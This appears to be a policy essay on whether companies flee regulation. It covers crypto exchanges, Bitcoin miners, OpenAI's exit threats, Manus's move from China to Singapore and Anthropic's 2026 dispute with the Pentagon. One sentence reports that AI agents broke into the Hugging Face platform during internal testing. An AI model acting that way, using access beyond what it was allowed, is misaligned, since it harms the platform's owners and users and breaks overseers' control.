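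Enforcement changed sharply in 2025. On 27 March, Trump pardoned BitMEX, its founders and Dwyer (Lowenstein Sandler, 2025). In April, the Justice Department disbanded its cryptocurrency enforcement team and told prosecutors to stop using criminal cases to regulate the industry. Trump pardoned Zhao in October, and the White House described his prosecution as part of a "war on cryptocurrency" (Reuters' *US President Trump pardons Binance founder, White House says*, 2025). According to Semafor's *Trump pardons billionaire Binance founder* (2025), the pardon followed extensive lobbying by Zhao and Binance, which had boosted the Trump family's cryptocurrency interests by billions of dollars.

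If exchanges and developers now return to the United States, it will be hard to tell which change brought them back, because Congress and the regulators also began writing clearer rules in 2025. The pardons could also affect decisions about location, because an executive who expects an eventual pardon from a friendly president has less to fear from conviction, and so less reason either to leave or to obey the law.

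### Moving an exchange and moving an AI developer

A cryptocurrency exchange is among the easiest large businesses to move. It needs software, rented servers, a fairly small staff and control of its customers' coins, which it holds as secret digital keys. Training a leading AI model takes huge numbers of scarce chips in buildings with their own power supplies. These are harder to hide than an exchange's servers and much harder to replace.

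Selling access to a model that already exists is more like running an exchange. A developer could register in the Seychelles, rent servers in several countries and announce that it did not serve Americans while doing little to keep them out. If deploying the model were a crime in the United States, prosecutors could use the same kind of evidence they used against Binance. But the developer could give up its American customers more easily than Binance could. Traders need other traders to buy from and sell to, while a chatbot is just as useful to a French company if no Americans use it. If the developer really did exclude Americans, and had no staff or investors in the United States, prosecutors would lose most of their leverage over it.

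China's ban on Bitcoin mining is better evidence for the flight claim than anything the exchanges did, because it led miners to move heavy equipment abroad within months. Bitcoin miners run warehouses of specialised computers that process transactions and earn new coins. China had about 44% of the world's mining capacity when it began to shut the industry down in May 2021. By July, researchers at the University of Cambridge could detect no mining there, and by the end of August the American share had doubled to 35%. Miners shipped many of their machines to countries such as Kazakhstan and the United States.

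The miners had two advantages that an American AI developer might lack. China let them export their machines, whereas the United States already restricts exports of advanced AI chips and could refuse a licence. Mining machines also work independently, so an owner can sell some, ship others and restart them a few at a time, while a large training run needs thousands of chips working closely together. Some miners stayed in China. By September the Cambridge researchers again attributed about a fifth of the world's mining to China, and they suspected that many miners had hidden their location instead of leaving.

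## What technology companies did after threatening to leave

The founders of BitMEX and Binance went offshore without warning. Larger technology companies often warn that a law may force them out, so it is possible to check what they did next. In these warnings, "leaving" can mean no longer offering a product in one place, moving headquarters, or moving product development. Only moving development would help a company escape a ban on development at home.

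### OpenAI and the European Union

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the best-known threat to leave over AI rules in London on 24 May 2023. The European Union was drafting its AI Act, and the draft might have classed large models such as GPT-4 as "high risk", which would have brought extra safety duties. Altman said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). He added that OpenAI would try, but that there were technical limits to what was possible.

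He was talking about switching off a product. OpenAI did its development in San Francisco and could have continued there whatever the EU decided.

European politicians reacted badly. Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the law, said they would not be "blackmailed", according to The Decoder (2023). Digital Watch's *OpenAI CEO reverses position* reports that the EU's industry chief, Thierry Breton, also criticised the remark. Two days after making it, Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to operate in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). The Decoder commented that OpenAI never intended to hand such a large market to Google, which seems right.

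OpenAI had withdrawn from one EU country a few weeks earlier. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding privacy notices and an age check. A company can withdraw an online product overnight, and is likely to restore it if complying with the regulator is easy.

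The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives general-purpose models their own duties and does not automatically treat them as high risk. OpenAI had argued for years that they weren't high risk. However, two committees of the European Parliament had approved separate duties for such models about two weeks before Altman's threat, so it probably did not cause the change. Developers who break these duties face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, and the Act has no prison terms.

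OpenAI announced an office in Dublin that September. In August 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. A little over two years after Altman's remark, OpenAI's head of global affairs asked California to treat any company that signed the code as complying with the state's rules too, in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom titled *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane 2025).

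### California's safety bills

In OpenAI's (2024) letter opposing SB 1047, Jason Kwon predicted that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California. He also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a California congresswoman, who saw a risk that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California".

Most of these moves would not have exempted a company from the bill. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, called the prediction that companies would leave a "tired argument", because the bill would apply to any company that offered its services to Californians, wherever it was based. Incorporating outside California would not have helped either, since OpenAI and Anthropic were already Delaware companies and the bill would still have covered them. A developer could have avoided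 the bill by withholding its models from Californians, but it would have lost a market of nearly 40 million people.

When Kwon predicted an exodus on 21 August 2024, the bill no longer carried a risk of prison, so his prediction cannot have rested on that fear. Earlier versions had required developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener dropped that penalty on 15 August, and the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* states that the bill "imposes no new criminal liability".

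Other developers disagreed with him. Anthropic told Newsom that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its harms. Elon Musk, who had announced a month earlier that he would move X's headquarters out of California, supported the bill. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to LegiPlex, a legislative tracker.

Exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as less strict. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. While the legislature was considering it, OpenAI again warned about departures, this time by start-ups rather than by OpenAI itself. A letter from OpenAI's Chris Lehane urged the state to spare start-ups "a liability regime that pushes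 them out of California".

The industry put more effort into lobbying than into planning to leave. OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic connections, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman backed a new political fund that opposed AI regulation, and Meta set up its own. A company that can get a law weakened has little reason to move away from it. Legislators removed an audit requirement and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

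AI companies then expanded in California. By mid-2026, the property firm CBRE had counted 53 of them looking for 3.1 million square feet of San Francisco offices, according to The Real Deal's *SF leads nation in trimming office vacancy rate as AI drives demand* (2026). Anthropic already had more than a million square feet in the city. Kaufman (2026) reports in *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* that the company has since signed a 13-year lease for a building it will occupy in stages during 2027, and that its total staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026. OpenAI took a large lease in Silicon Valley in the second quarter of 2026, according to Neely's *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south* (2026).

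These leases are strong evidence against the prediction that state safety rules would empty California of AI developers, although SB 1047 would have been a better test than SB 53. They provide little evidence about the effects of a ban, because SB 53 lets developers continue everything they were doing before. Companies also train their models mostly in other states, so their offices only show where their researchers work.

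In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by covering models that are still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In July, agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing, and the law's reporting rules did not cover the incident. In September OpenAI backed four more state bills, including one on independent safety assessments, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

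OpenAI may have changed its mind because of the break-in, but it could also gain from stricter rules. An executive at an AI control company told Fortune (2026) that smaller competitors might find the new safeguards harder to afford. A large developer that has already paid for the safeguards would then have a reason to want the law and to stay where it applies.

### OpenAI's reported discussions about leaving California

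OpenAI began as a non-profit and later added a for-profit arm, which it wanted to restructure to raise money more freely. A $19 billion funding deal depended on the plan, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could have opposed because he supervises charities. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators obstructed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be based in California and had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025).

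Moving its headquarters out of California would probably not have freed OpenAI from supervision by the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. His office also supervises non-profits incorporated in other states if they do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI's non-profit was already a Delaware corporation. Bonta could still have gone to court over the charity's Californian assets if the headquarters had moved to Texas.

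If OpenAI was threatening to leave California, it did so only indirectly. According to Asianet Newsable's summary of a later Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI spent months stressing how much California's economy depended on it. But Altman reportedly promised Bonta that OpenAI would not leave or sue if he blocked the plan. Bonta let the restructuring go ahead on 28 October. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists among the concessions he secured a commitment that OpenAI would remain "right here in California".

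The signed agreement, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), is looser than that. OpenAI agreed to keep the headquarters of both the non-profit and the new company in California, subject to the non-profit's mission and the directors' legal duties. To move either out of the state, it must give the attorney general 21 days' written notice. He can hire experts to review the move at OpenAI's expense, and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. The agreement mentions hiring more Californians only in its preamble, and it does not stop OpenAI from moving researchers or building data centres elsewhere.

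Bonta got this promise because OpenAI needed something from him. OpenAI also agreed that a safety committee of the non-profit would keep the power to halt model releases. A government that licensed AI development could bargain in the same way. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new department could require a developer to give notice of any relocation as a condition of its charter. But the department would have nothing similar to offer a company whose main project the bill had banned.

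### Threats by other technology companies

The table follows the three OpenAI cases and several well-known threats from outside AI to their outcomes.

| Who and when | Law or dispute | Kind of exit threatened | What the company did | Whether the law changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | EU AI Act | Withdrawing a product | Stayed and opened an office in Dublin | Yes, but the change was under way before the threat |
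| OpenAI, 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Departure of engineers and entrepreneurs | Stayed | Governor vetoed the bill |
| OpenAI, 2025 (reported, denied) | California's review of its restructuring | Moving headquarters | Stayed and promised to keep its headquarters there | Attorney general approved the plan with conditions |
| Google, 2021 | Australian law on paying for news | Withdrawing its search engine | Stayed and signed deals with publishers | Yes, before it passed |
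| Facebook, 2021 | Same Australian law | Withdrawing news | Blocked news for about a week | Yes, before it passed |
| Meta, 2023 | Canada's Online News Act | Withdrawing news | Blocked news | No change that satisfied Meta |
| Uber and Lyft, 2016 | Austin's fingerprint checks for drivers | Withdrawing from the city | Left for a year, then returned | Yes, Texas overrode the city |
| WhatsApp and Signal, 2023 | UK Online Safety Act | Refusing to comply, even if that meant losing the UK | Stayed | No, but ministers promised restraint |
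| Tesla, 2020 | County order closing its factory during the pandemic | Moving headquarters and future projects | Moved headquarters in 2021, kept the factory | County let the factory reopen within days |
| X, 2024 | California law on pupils' gender identity | Moving headquarters | Moved headquarters to Texas | No |

Google and Facebook faced the same Australian law, which could force them to pay publishers for news. Google would have had to give up its whole search business in the country to avoid the law, so it negotiated. Facebook could avoid it by removing only news, which it did. Facebook restored news after the government agreed to consider any deals a platform had already made with publishers when deciding whether to apply the law to that platform.

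After Canada passed a similar law, Meta, Facebook's parent company, blocked news there in August 2023 and had not restored it two years later. Meta said that news links made up less than 3% of what Canadians saw in their Facebook feeds. Google threatened to remove news from its Canadian search results but then agreed to pay about C$100 million a year.

Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace Austin's rule that drivers be fingerprinted. They lost in May 2016 and stopped service in the city two days later. Smaller ride services that accepted fingerprinting took much of their business, but Uber and Lyft returned a year later when a state law overrode Austin's rule. They got their way by appealing to a higher level of government, which an American developer facing a federal ban could not do.

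In Britain, the dispute was over a power to make messaging services search private messages for child abuse images. WhatsApp and Signal encrypt messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them, and both said they would not weaken the encryption. The government kept the power in the Act but told Parliament in September 2023 that the regulator would use it only where searching messages was technically feasible. Both services still operate in Britain.

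Musk moved two headquarters, but much less of the development work. Tesla put its new factory in Texas, but in 2023 it opened a global engineering headquarters in Palo Alto, California. When X closed its San Francisco office in 2024, it planned to move the staff to other Bay Area offices, including an engineering space shared with xAI. The school law that Musk gave as the final reason for moving X did not apply to the company.

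### Why threats are a poor sample

Companies carried out three of the table's six threats to withdraw a product or service and two of its three threats about headquarters. These fractions are not a reliable forecast, partly because people remember the dramatic cases.

A threat may also succeed, and then the company never has to carry it out. HSBC's review of its London headquarters may be an example. Suppose 20 companies threaten to leave and 10 of them mean it. If governments can't tell which ones are sincere and give way to half of each group, five companies leave. A quarter of the threats are then carried out, although half were sincere.

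Companies risk little by bluffing, which biases the record in the other direction. Altman reversed himself within two days and faced no visible consequences. A company that expects to comply can still say it will leave, in the hope of a milder law.

The table leaves out companies that move without threatening to, such as an exchange that registers in the Seychelles from the beginning or a developer that does its next round of hiring in another country. This gap matters most for criminal law, because an executive who announces that a company is moving abroad to continue forbidden work gives prosecutors evidence of intent and perhaps time to make an arrest. The people who most seriously plan to escape a law may therefore rarely threaten to leave, even if public threats are common while a government is considering the bill.

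### What the real exits had in common

Companies withdrew products when they could give up a small part of their business and keep the rest. News mattered little to Facebook, and Austin was one city among hundreds for Uber. The companies also worried that other governments would copy the rule, so they had reason to accept a local loss to discourage copying. Withdrawal ended their duties under the law, because the law applied only to what they offered in that place. They could also return within days if the law changed.

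A foreign developer in a country that bans the deployment of certain models would be in much the same position, and would probably withdraw those models if the market was small. After California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, Waymo also took them off freeways in its other markets, though it didn't have to, as Lansing (2026) describes in *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability*.

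The headquarters moves were also easy because Musk had enough control to decide on them himself. Tesla and X could keep engineers in California, where other technology companies had attracted the kind of people Tesla and X wanted to hire.

None of the companies in the table moved its development work beyond the reach of the law it objected to. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because none of these laws prohibited the development work, and companies could comply with most of them by paying money or completing paperwork.

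Hardly any of these disputes involved a threat of prison. Under the UK Online Safety Act, senior managers can face up to two years for some offences, such as failing to prevent their company from withholding information from the regulator, but WhatsApp and Signal were objecting to the Act's threat to encryption. Tesla's dispute came closest to a test of personal criminal risk. Breaking the county's health order was a minor crime that could in principle bring a short jail term. Musk reopened the factory in May 2020 while the order still applied, and tweeted that if the police arrested anyone, it should be only him. The police arrested nobody, and within days the county approved a plan for reopening. Tesla moved its headquarters the following year, long after any danger of arrest had passed.

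## Manus: a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore

Manus, a Chinese AI start-up, moved its development work abroad. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. In the summer of 2025 it laid off staff in China and became a Singapore company, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). Meta bought it that December, and four months later the Chinese government ordered Meta to undo the purchase.

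### Why Manus left China

The company's product, also called Manus, is an AI agent that browses the internet, writes reports and carries out other tasks with little human help. Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025. The agent runs on top of Western companies' models, according to China Money Network's *Tencent Enters Talks to Acquire Manus After Meta's Deal Falls Through* (2026). Because Butterfly Effect did not train a leading language model of its own, it needed no large data centre and was far easier to move than a frontier developer.

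Manus needed foreign investors. Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company in the spring of 2025, a few months after the United States began restricting American investment in Chinese AI companies. Manus then closed its Chinese offices and its parent re-incorporated in Singapore, which allowed it to avoid those restrictions, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). Chinese press reports at the time said that Manus had about 120 staff in China and that about 40 core engineers were moving.

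Singapore also offered access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which the two companies did not offer in China, and to the best chips, which American export controls kept out of China. Entrepreneur's *Singapore-Based Manus Is Independent Again* adds that Manus was looking for international customers.

Manus left China largely to escape American rules about Chinese companies. No Chinese law prohibited its work, and neither country had a criminal AI statute that threatened its founders. The case therefore does little to show what makes executives leave, but it is good evidence of what a home state can do once they have left.

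### The sale to Meta and its reversal

Meta completed its purchase of Manus on 29 December 2025 for more than $2 billion. By then, Manus was earning subscription revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta said Manus would shut down its operations in China.

Accounts differ on which Chinese government body opened the review, and when. Quartz (2026) says the commerce ministry began investigating in January. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, attributes the January review to the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning agency. Other coverage dates the review to April. Most likely, both bodies were involved. The ministry announced on 8 January that it would check the deal against rules on export controls, technology transfer and overseas investment, and the NDRC later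 made the decision.

In March the NDRC summoned Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, and its chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both men were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign-investment rules and then told them they could not leave China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The Manila Times' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) adds that they could still travel inside the country. The Financial Times relied on anonymous sources, but Quartz cites a similar account from Reuters. Neither account mentions a criminal charge.

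On 27 April the NDRC published a one-line statement prohibiting foreign investment in Manus and requiring the parties to withdraw from the deal (Crellin, 2026, *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*). It gave them several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China's block*.

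Unwinding the deal was difficult because Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products (The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). According to Stan's *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (2026), Meta cut the start-up off from its data systems in June and told staff to phase Manus out, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back. Three early investors, the Chinese technology group Tencent and the venture capital firms HSG and ZhenFund, then organised a buyback at about the price Meta had paid. In August, 凤凰网's *外媒：收购Meta持股，腾讯将成Manus最大股东* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reported that Tencent would become Manus's largest shareholder.

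Manus announced the separation on 11 August. By early September it was operating independently under its original founders, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026). On 8 October its parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million from Tencent, HSG, ZhenFund, Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) also cites a June report that Manus was considering a joint venture incorporated in China, as a possible step towards a Hong Kong listing. A source told Reuters that the listing process would not start before 2027.

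As of early December 2026, Manus appears to be an independent company, still based in Singapore, with mostly Chinese backers. It is less clear whether its founders can travel. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that Beijing planned to lift their travel ban and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026). Neither the government nor Manus seems to have confirmed his return since then.

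### Blocking the foreign buyer

China stopped the sale under foreign investment rules that took effect in 2021. The rules let the government examine an investment for national security risks, prohibit it, and require the investor to undo a deal that has already closed. Zhou (2026), a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* that this was probably the first publicly reported prohibition of a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector.

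On paper, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but the Chinese rules also cover indirect investment in Chinese businesses. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* points out that regulators could claim authority because Manus had built its product in Beijing and Wuhan. An American government could make a similar argument about a model that a company developed in San Francisco before moving to Abu Dhabi.

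But this power works only when there is a foreign investor to block. Beijing took no public action in the five months between the move and the sale. If Manus had financed itself from its revenue and never sold a large stake to a foreigner, the NDRC would have had little to prohibit.

Meta also had reason to obey. Facebook and Instagram are blocked in China, but Chinese companies buy advertising on them to reach customers elsewhere, and in 2024 Meta earned about $18 billion from advertisers based in China. A buyer with no business in China might have ignored the order and kept Manus.

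### Controlling the technology

China's export controls apply to a company's move abroad whether or not anyone buys the company. China keeps a list of technologies that companies need a licence to send abroad, and a transfer to a company's own subsidiary can count as an export. In 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing for a sale of TikTok, China added personalised recommendation technology to the list, which gave Beijing a say in any sale. Officials never said publicly whether Manus had needed a licence to take its software to Singapore.

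A future start-up would have clearer notice than Manus did of which technologies China restricts. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry published a draft list of 23 AI technologies for export control, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers installing a restricted model overseas, but not giving foreigners access to it through a website or app. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk.

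If the draft becomes law, a start-up in Wuhan could still sell a listed agent to customers in France, but it would probably need a licence to give the code to a new subsidiary in Singapore. Chinese companies could therefore earn money abroad without taking their technology there. This would remove one reason to move, though it would not help a company that wanted American investors.

The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. A founder could try to build a new company abroad around a model their old company had published. A company like Manus rents its most valuable component from foreign suppliers, so China's list could cover only the software around it. Forty engineers who remember how that software works might well write a new version within months. Using knowledge gained in China could still break the rules, but would be hard to detect.

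### Controlling the people

China addresses that problem by restricting travel. Its officials have long been able to cite national security to stop citizens from leaving, and Fortune notes that they routinely do this to people who may come under investigation. Under rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, China can refuse exit to a citizen who breaks the rules on technology exports if the breach endangers its industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). Someone who commits crimes abroad that endanger national security can be kept in China for six months to three years after returning. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told AFP in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that such grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily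 adjusted".

Officials have also imposed some controls less publicly. Leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to travel abroad since early 2026, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026). In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission too, even for short trips (Hindustan Times' *Spouses, children of key Chinese AI talent will need permission to travel* (2026)). Bloomberg cautioned that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted employee's family, according to the Taiwanese site Newtalk (2026). An engineer allowed to attend a conference in Singapore is much more likely to come back if their family has to stay in China.

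These controls work without a conviction, an extradition request or even a charge. They are hard to reconcile with freedom of movement, and a democracy that copied them would face serious legal challenges.

### What moved and what China could still reach

The table separates the parts of the company that moved from the ways China could still affect them.

| Part of the business | Where it was after the move | What China could still do |
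|---|---|---|
| Legal home and headquarters | Singapore | Treat the company as Chinese when a foreigner tried to buy it |
| Core engineers | Mostly Singapore | Little, as long as they stayed abroad |
| Software | Singapore | Claim that taking it abroad had required a licence |
| Language models | Rented from Western companies | Nothing directly |
| Founders | Singapore, until March 2026 | Stop them from leaving once they visited China |
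| Relatives in China | China | Restrict their travel |

The relocation protected most of the staff and the work. Quartz reports that former Manus employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office while their founders were stuck in China. Beijing had leverage over Xiao and Ji because they accepted the invitation to the meeting. Their reasons for going are not public. Perhaps they expected a routine discussion, or thought that refusing would make things worse for the company or for people they knew in China. If they had stayed in Singapore, Beijing would have had to request their extradition, and breaking Chinese investment rules is unlikely to be a crime in Singapore.

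Manus could move because it rented its models from other companies, but renting also made it dependent on those suppliers. Early versions of the agent ran partly on Anthropic's Claude, and since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by Chinese groups, wherever they are based. The return to Chinese ownership could therefore end Manus's access to some of the models it rented.

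### Other companies that left China

Chinese technology companies had moved to Singapore before. Fortune cites TikTok, which set up its international headquarters there while the United States was threatening to ban it, and the fashion retailer Shein, which became a Singaporean company before a planned listing in New York. Neither move ended the company's political troubles. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated video presenters, started in Shenzhen, moved to Los Angeles and raised money from Benchmark in 2024. Beijing has not publicly tried to reverse its move. It moved earlier than Manus, when Beijing was paying less attention to AI start-ups, and it has not sold itself to an American technology giant.

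Observers expect the Manus case to discourage imitators. Duncan Clark, who chairs the consultancy BDA China, said founders would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China", according to IBTimes UK. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* describes a chilling effect on founders. These are informed guesses, because nobody seems to have counted relocations before and after the order. Beijing also tightened its scrutiny of American investment in Chinese AI companies in April, so it would be hard to tell what had caused any fall in relocations.

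The case may also encourage some people to leave sooner. According to InternetUA, Bloomberg suggested that ambitious specialists may have to choose between staying in China and going abroad early in their careers. A founder who builds a company in Singapore from the start has no code written in China for the NDRC to claim, and travel controls on well-known engineers don't stop people who leave before they become known.

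### Whether China undid the move

Manus gives some support to the claim that AI companies can flee. It moved its core team within months, and for half a year afterwards nobody publicly tried to bring it back. Meta then had access to the technology for several months, and Beijing cannot undo what Meta's engineers learned. The NDRC's order did not require Manus to leave Singapore. In July the Chinese news site 钛媒体 reported, in *Manus收购案现重大转机，腾讯或成最大股东*, that Manus would keep operating from there and would not become part of Tencent. Beijing restricted more people after the case, which suggests that officials still see departures as a risk.

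The opposite argument relies on who controls the company now. Meta no longer owns Manus, and Benchmark is not among the investors reported in the buyback or the October funding round. Manus plans to hire in China again, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China's Rejection of Meta's Acquisition* (2026). In *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, Yu (2026) presents the funding as a return to China.

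China reversed the sale much more completely than the relocation. It could reverse the sale because the founders came to Beijing, the buyer had Chinese revenue to protect, and Chinese investors were willing to pay about $2 billion. A state without those advantages would probably have recovered much less.

Manus also lost little by giving in. Its annualized revenue had grown to about $500 million by June, helped by Meta's advertising systems, and it could continue the same work with new funding. China wanted that work to continue under Chinese ownership, whereas a government enforcing a ban could not let the banned work continue.

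## Anthropic's conflict with the US government in 2026

Like Manus, the American developer Anthropic came into conflict with its home government in 2026. The Trump administration barred it from federal work, threatened it with criminal consequences, and forced its two newest models offline for 18 days. Anthropic stayed in the United States, although no other leading developer has had such strong reasons to leave.

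### The dispute over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers forbade lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

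On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). If it refused, he would designate it a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

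Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this ban could have cut Anthropic off from Amazon and Google, which supply much of its computing power and also sell to the Pentagon.

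The formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that it applied only to customers using Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, and that the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

### Trump's threat of criminal consequences

In his post of 27 February, Trump wrote that Anthropic had better "be helpful during this phase out period", or he would use the full power of the presidency to make it comply, "with major civil and criminal consequences to follow". He named no offence. The threat covered a refusal to help with the phase-out (Defense One, 2026), not the company's refusal to change its terms.

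Anthropic removed the grounds for the threat within a week, when Amodei promised to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with support from its engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed. No criminal charges seem to have followed.

The threat therefore gave Anthropic's executives a reason to stay. If they had moved the company abroad in March and abandoned its military customers, they would have done what Trump had threatened to punish.

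### Two court cases with opposite results

As Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, Hegseth had made two designations under different statutes, so the company had to challenge them in different courts. It sued in March. On 26 March Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the first designation and Trump's ban on federal use of Anthropic's AI (CBS News, *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it and had given it no proper chance to respond first.

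The second case went worse for Anthropic. In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is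 Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Being an American company helped Anthropic in court. Lin based her decision partly on constitutional rights to free speech and due process. She noted that the supply-chain law lacks the usual procedures for excluding a contractor, presumably because most adversaries are foreign and have no due process rights. A developer that had moved its staff and legal home to London could still have brought some claims, especially through an American subsidiary, but its constitutional case would probably have been weaker.

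### Britain's approach

The Financial Times reported on 5 April that British officials hoped to benefit from the dispute. Staff at the science ministry had drafted proposals for Anthropic to expand its London office and to list its shares in London as well as in the United States. According to Reuters, the prime minister's office supported the proposals, and officials intended to present them to Amodei when he visited in late May. AI News reported that Anthropic already had about 200 employees in Britain and had appointed Rishi Sunak, a former prime minister, as an adviser.

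The officials behind the plan called a dual listing "the dream" but thought it unlikely, according to Particle.news' *UK Courts Anthropic With London Expansion Push and Possible Dual Listing*. Neither proposal would have required Anthropic to leave the United States. A larger London office could have made a later move easier, but most of the staff would have stayed in California.

### The export-control directive of 12 June

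Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked requests that might help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to defend computer systems.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government directive under export-control law. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone the same day. Its older models stayed available.

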